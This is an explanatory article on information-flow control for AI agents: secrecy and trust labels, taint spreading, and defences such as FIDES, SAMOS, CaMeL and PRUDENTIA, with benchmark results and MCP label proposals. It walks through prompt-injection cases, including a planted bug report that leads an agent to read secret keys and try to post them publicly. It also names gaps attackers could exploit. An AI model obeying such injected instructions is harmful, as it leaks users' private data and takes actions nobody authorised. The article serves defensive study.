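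When a model writes output after reading several texts, the software can't determine which of them influenced the output, so it treats them all as having influenced it. The output gets the highest secrecy and the lowest trust of those texts. If public and trusted count as 0, and private and untrusted as 1, the software takes the larger number for each label. The price list is private and trusted (1, 0) and the web page is public and untrusted (0, 1), so a summary of both is private and untrusted (1, 1). The untrusted label is also called a taint because it spreads to whatever the model produces from the data.

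A secrecy label can also list the people who may read something. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One from Priya previews the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Only people who could read both emails may read a reply based on both, so the reply's label is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, and the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply. The example involves no attacker, so the labels also prevent accidental leaks.

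### A session, call by call

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports in a public GitHub project. The agent can read reports, read and write project files, and post public comments. The developer has blocked the comment tool from running if the context contains private data, and the file-writing tool from running if the context contains untrusted data.

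An attacker files a bug report with instructions for the agent, and in the worst case the model obeys them.

| Call | Label of the result | Context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start of session) | – | Public, trusted | – |
| Read the bug report | Public, untrusted | Public, untrusted | Allowed |
| Read a file of secret keys | Private, trusted | Private, untrusted | Allowed |
| Post a comment containing the keys | – | Private, untrusted | Blocked, because the context is private |
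| Overwrite a settings file | – | Private, untrusted | Blocked, because the context is untrusted |

The client stops both harmful calls without having to recognise the attack. Depending on the settings, it can show the user an approval prompt instead of blocking a call.

The labels describe the whole context, so after the second read the client would block even a comment that said only "thank you". If the agent had read the bug report but not the keys, the attacker could still have made it post a false or insulting comment, because the comment tool has no limit on untrusted data.

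### Stopping leaks and stopping outsiders' instructions

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two rules. The secrecy rule lets a tool send data only to people allowed to read it. The trust rule lets a sensitive tool run only if no untrusted data influenced the call.

Suppose an agent has read the payroll file and a stranger's email. The secrecy rule stops the agent from sending the payroll to the stranger. But the rule doesn't stop the agent from making a payment or deleting a calendar because of the email, since neither action reveals a secret. It also lets the agent send a message to the head of personnel, who is allowed to read the payroll, even if the stranger's text caused the agent to send it. The trust rule would block all three actions.

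The trust rule has a gap too, since it doesn't block the model's own mistakes. If everything in the context is trusted, the rule allows the agent to send the payroll to a customer, on the assumption that the user wanted this. That is reasonable if the user asked for it, but the model may have picked the wrong recipient.

A client can require both rules for a tool that sends data, or accept either one. Requiring both is safer but blocks more useful work. Microsoft's example, which covers messages to a Teams channel, accepts either one. The client allows the message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the content. Otherwise it asks the user and lists the people who would newly see the information. It looks up the current members before deciding, so the check includes a customer who joined the channel since yesterday.

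Neither rule stops every leak. If an agent reads a private file and then decides whether to make a harmless public call, an observer may learn something from that decision. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every public action after the agent reads anything private. The rules also don't guarantee correct answers, since an email can still contain an instruction that makes a model return an empty summary.

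### Labelling tools at a gateway

SAMOS, which Ntousakis presented at Brown University in May 2026, assigns labels to tools, not to individual pieces of data. Each tool has one label for the secrecy of what it reads and another for the secrecy of the places it writes to, and each label is either "high" or "low". The user points the client at a gateway, a program between the client and the servers that checks every call and tracks the session's label. The agent needs no changes.

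The system was shown to block the GitHub attack from the previous section. The agent reads issues in a public repository, so the gateway marks the session as low. When the injected instruction leads the agent to request a file from a private repository, the gateway detects the mismatch and blocks the read.

This is stricter than the ordinary secrecy rule, which would allow the read and block only the later publication. SAMOS has no trust labels, so in effect it uses "public" to mean "untrusted". That works for GitHub issues, which any stranger can write, but it would work badly for email, where a stranger's message arrives in a private mailbox. SAMOS would also block a developer who looked something up in a public project before opening private code, even though nothing was wrong.

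Ntousakis acknowledges that two levels may be too few for complicated cases, and that developers or administrators have to label the tools by hand, which takes work and may produce inconsistent labels. IBM Research also describes manual labels as typical of such systems. The design also depends on tools behaving honestly. To limit the damage from one that doesn't, the administrator can restrict each tool to the files, programs and network addresses it declares it needs. The evidence for SAMOS is a single case study, which didn't measure how many ordinary tasks it would block.

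A gateway also has to know which calls belong to the same session. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol dropped its session identifier in July 2026, two months after SAMOS appeared. A gateway that tracks taint now needs another way to group calls, such as an identifier from the client. If it groups them wrongly, it could treat a tainted session as clean.

Administrators could avoid some labelling by using tools' existing annotations. Microsoft suggests treating results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. A read-only tool could always run if it had no outside contact, and otherwise only if its arguments were public. This would prevent web searches from leaking private data, but only if the annotations are accurate.

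### Why labels that only tighten restrict long sessions

Under the combining rule, a context can become more secret or less trusted, but never the reverse. One web page makes the whole session untrusted, and later trusted results don't change that. If each result has a 10% chance of containing outsider text, the chance that the context is still trusted is 0.9ⁿ after n results, or 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. The list of people allowed to read the context also shrinks as results are added, and after an agent has read a few dozen emails between different people, the user may be the only person left on it.

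Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. They ran an ordinary agent with and without label checks, and compared it with FIDES, their own system, which hides some data from the model. The agents used GPT-4o, and this part of the test included no attacks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
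|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With checks, the ordinary agent completed about a fifth of the Slack tasks instead of nearly all. Travel tasks were unaffected because many travel tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no secrets leaked.

The designers intended some of these blocks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to pay a bill. If an outsider could have written the file, the trust rule forbids the payment, and the client can't tell from the label whether the bill is genuine.

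Real sessions may last much longer than these tasks. In Microsoft's product, an untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless someone explicitly drops it, which Microsoft lists as a limitation. The company is considering labels that apply to single messages or expire when the client condenses old text. Expiry would need care, because a summary of an attacker's text may still contain the attacker's instruction.

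### Hiding data from the model

FIDES avoids much of the tightening by keeping untrusted data out of the context. It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern but puts only untrusted data into variables. If a mail tool returns a trusted date and an untrusted message, the model sees the date and a variable name in place of the message. The context stays trusted, and the model can still pass the message to another tool.

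Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The acting model's next step depends on what the emails contain, so it sends them to a quarantined model that may answer only yes or no, and the client lets the acting model see that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the software passes to the calendar. FIDES records each answer's type along with its labels, so a rule can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email but refuse free text from it.

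The acting model can also open a variable and read the full text, but the context then becomes untrusted. The rules are necessary because the model has this option. The ordinary agent allowed 152 successful injections, while FIDES allowed 21 without label checks and none with them.

The zero excludes three successes that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted but the researchers rejected after inspecting them by hand. They excluded cases such as calls that the client had blocked and messages that the rules permitted. More importantly, AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of the fields that attacks will use in its own systems, and one missing label could let an attack through.

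With the checks on, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with about 42% for the ordinary agent, which completed about 84% without checks. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o having trouble with variables and sometimes confusing their names. With OpenAI's o1, a model built for longer reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models date from 2024, so current ones should do better, though they still can't complete tasks that the rules forbid.

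CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the two sides more strictly. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model writes a complete plan from the user's request, and a quarantined model handles the untrusted data. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before every tool call. The plan is a short program in restricted Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information will flow, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

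The acting model in CaMeL can't change its plan after seeing a tool result. This is a problem for requests such as "do the tasks due today in my to-do app", where the steps depend on what the list contains. FIDES can handle such a request by opening the list, but the client may then block the steps that follow.

According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, a modest drop from the 84% solved by an undefended system. This result isn't directly comparable with FIDES's average of 50%, because each team had to write its own labels and rules, and the choice of model makes a large difference. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the gap between CaMeL and undefended systems will narrow as models get better at planning and writing code.

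### Using labels to decide when to ask

Comparisons like 77% against 84% may be unfair to the defended systems. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the defended agent works without human help, while the undefended one acts as if someone had approved everything. The paper therefore proposes counting the approvals an agent needs to finish its tasks safely.

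The PRUDENTIA agent adds three things to FIDES. It tells the model what the labels and rules are, so the model can plan around them. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. The model can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which means declaring it trusted.

In the researchers' example, a harmless email lists ten tasks, each of which needs a sensitive call. If the agent simply reads the email, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each of the ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can make all ten without asking again.

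They tested four designs on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The approvals are totals over all the tasks the agent completed, averaged over five runs.

| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every sensitive call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

Labels alone removed a third of the approvals, and hiding data removed many more. PRUDENTIA's extra features barely changed the number of approvals with this model. With o4-mini, they reduced approvals from 36.8 to 19.2, while the share of tasks completed fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

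In a second test, agents commented or voted on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages that contained injected instructions. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and stopped every attack. Between 15% and 61% of attacks diverted the ordinary agent, depending on the model and the site. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks in every case, because the injected text often confused the ordinary agent. These tasks suit the method unusually well, since an agent can vote for a post without reading it.

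The approval counts come from sessions without attacks, and the security results assume that a person would stop any harmful call. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands, which casts doubt on that assumption. Fewer prompts may help people pay attention, but endorsement makes each answer matter more. When approving ten calls separately, a user sees each action and can refuse the one that looks wrong. To endorse an email safely, the user has to notice any harmful instruction in the text before the agent has proposed anything, and a mistake lets every later call through. Endorsement seems best suited to short texts from people the user knows.

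Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the prompts to future work. They allow no equivalent of endorsement for secrets, because whether private data may be shared depends heavily on the situation. Instead, the user separately approves each call that would share such data.

A client can also use labels more simply, by asking the user to approve more kinds of calls once the context is untrusted. This reduced harm in the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues.

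### Labels in products

Wang and colleagues found eight research papers on trust labels but no trust labels in any of the 21 production systems they examined in April 2026. They attribute this gap only partly to the effort involved. Users would also have to think about where data came from and how labels combine, which is not how most people think about their work.

Products have since begun to use labels, mostly without asking users to assign them. In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a code library for building agents. The feature is experimental and works only in Python, and developers have to switch it on. They can also run it without blocking any calls, to see which ones it would have stopped. GitHub's MCP server can now label its results if the user turns this on. GitHub's Copilot CLI has an experimental setting that enforces rules for some of that server's tools,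 but not yet for other MCP servers.

The default labels matter because developers will forget to label some tools. Microsoft said in its May announcement that the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, but its documentation now gives the default for tool results as untrusted and public. The newer default is safer against injected instructions, but if a developer forgets to label a customer database, its contents are still marked as public and the secrecy rule won't protect them.

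GitHub's server labels everything from public repositories as public and untrusted, and everything from private ones as private and trusted. This needs no manual work and is right in most cases. It goes wrong when a private repository contains text copied from outside, because the client would then trust that text.

GitHub also uses trust labels in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents automatically on software projects. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes levels based on who wrote something and whether a project maintainer has accepted it. Code that a maintainer has merged ranks highest, and text from unknown accounts ranks near the bottom. The maintainer sets a minimum level, and the system removes anything below it before the agent sees it. An agent that reviews code can work with merged material alone, while one that sorts bug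 reports needs a lower minimum. Maintainers can also endorse a single comment with a thumbs-up, which raises its level without requiring them to know about labels.

Filtering prevents the taint from spreading, but the agent can't use the content that is filtered out. The system also records which data is secret but doesn't yet enforce that secrecy, so it can't prevent an agent from copying private data into a public project.

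Users still have little control over how these systems assign trust. Michael and Roesner found that the proposed systems often let users label their own requests, but usually not outside data or tools. That may be acceptable for a GitHub issue, which strangers can obviously write, but only the user knows whether a particular supplier's emails deserve trust.

### The proposal for MCP

Labels would be more useful if all servers supplied them in the same form. SEP-1913, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub, would add trust and sensitivity annotations to MCP. These would describe the data in a particular result or request, whereas MCP's current annotations describe what a tool does. The summary quoted on the page for *SEP-1862* (2025), a related proposal, lists marks for sensitive data, private data, outside content and suspected malicious activity, and a record of where the data came from. A search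 tool could label each result separately.

Under the proposal, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, and a yes-or-no mark stays on once any source has set it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Long sessions would therefore become more restricted, as they do in the other systems, unless clients also hid data or started new sessions.

Staff from GitHub and OpenAI wrote the proposal after running into gaps in the existing annotations. The proposal was listed as a Model Context Protocol (MCP) draft in March 2026 and was still a draft in July. Microsoft plans to bring its own work on labels and rules to the MCP community. Its prototypes put labels in MCP's existing general-purpose field for extra information, so older clients can ignore them. That makes the labels easy to try out, but they protect only users whose client reads the field.

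Even an accepted standard would depend on honest servers. A malicious server could label an attacker's text as trusted, so clients would need to treat these labels as cautiously as tool annotations. Tool descriptions are a harder problem. Kolluri and colleagues assume that they are trustworthy and leave attacks through them out of scope. If a client labelled an unknown server's descriptions as untrusted, the whole session would be untrusted from the start and the trust rule would block every sensitive call, so such a server still needs its own session.
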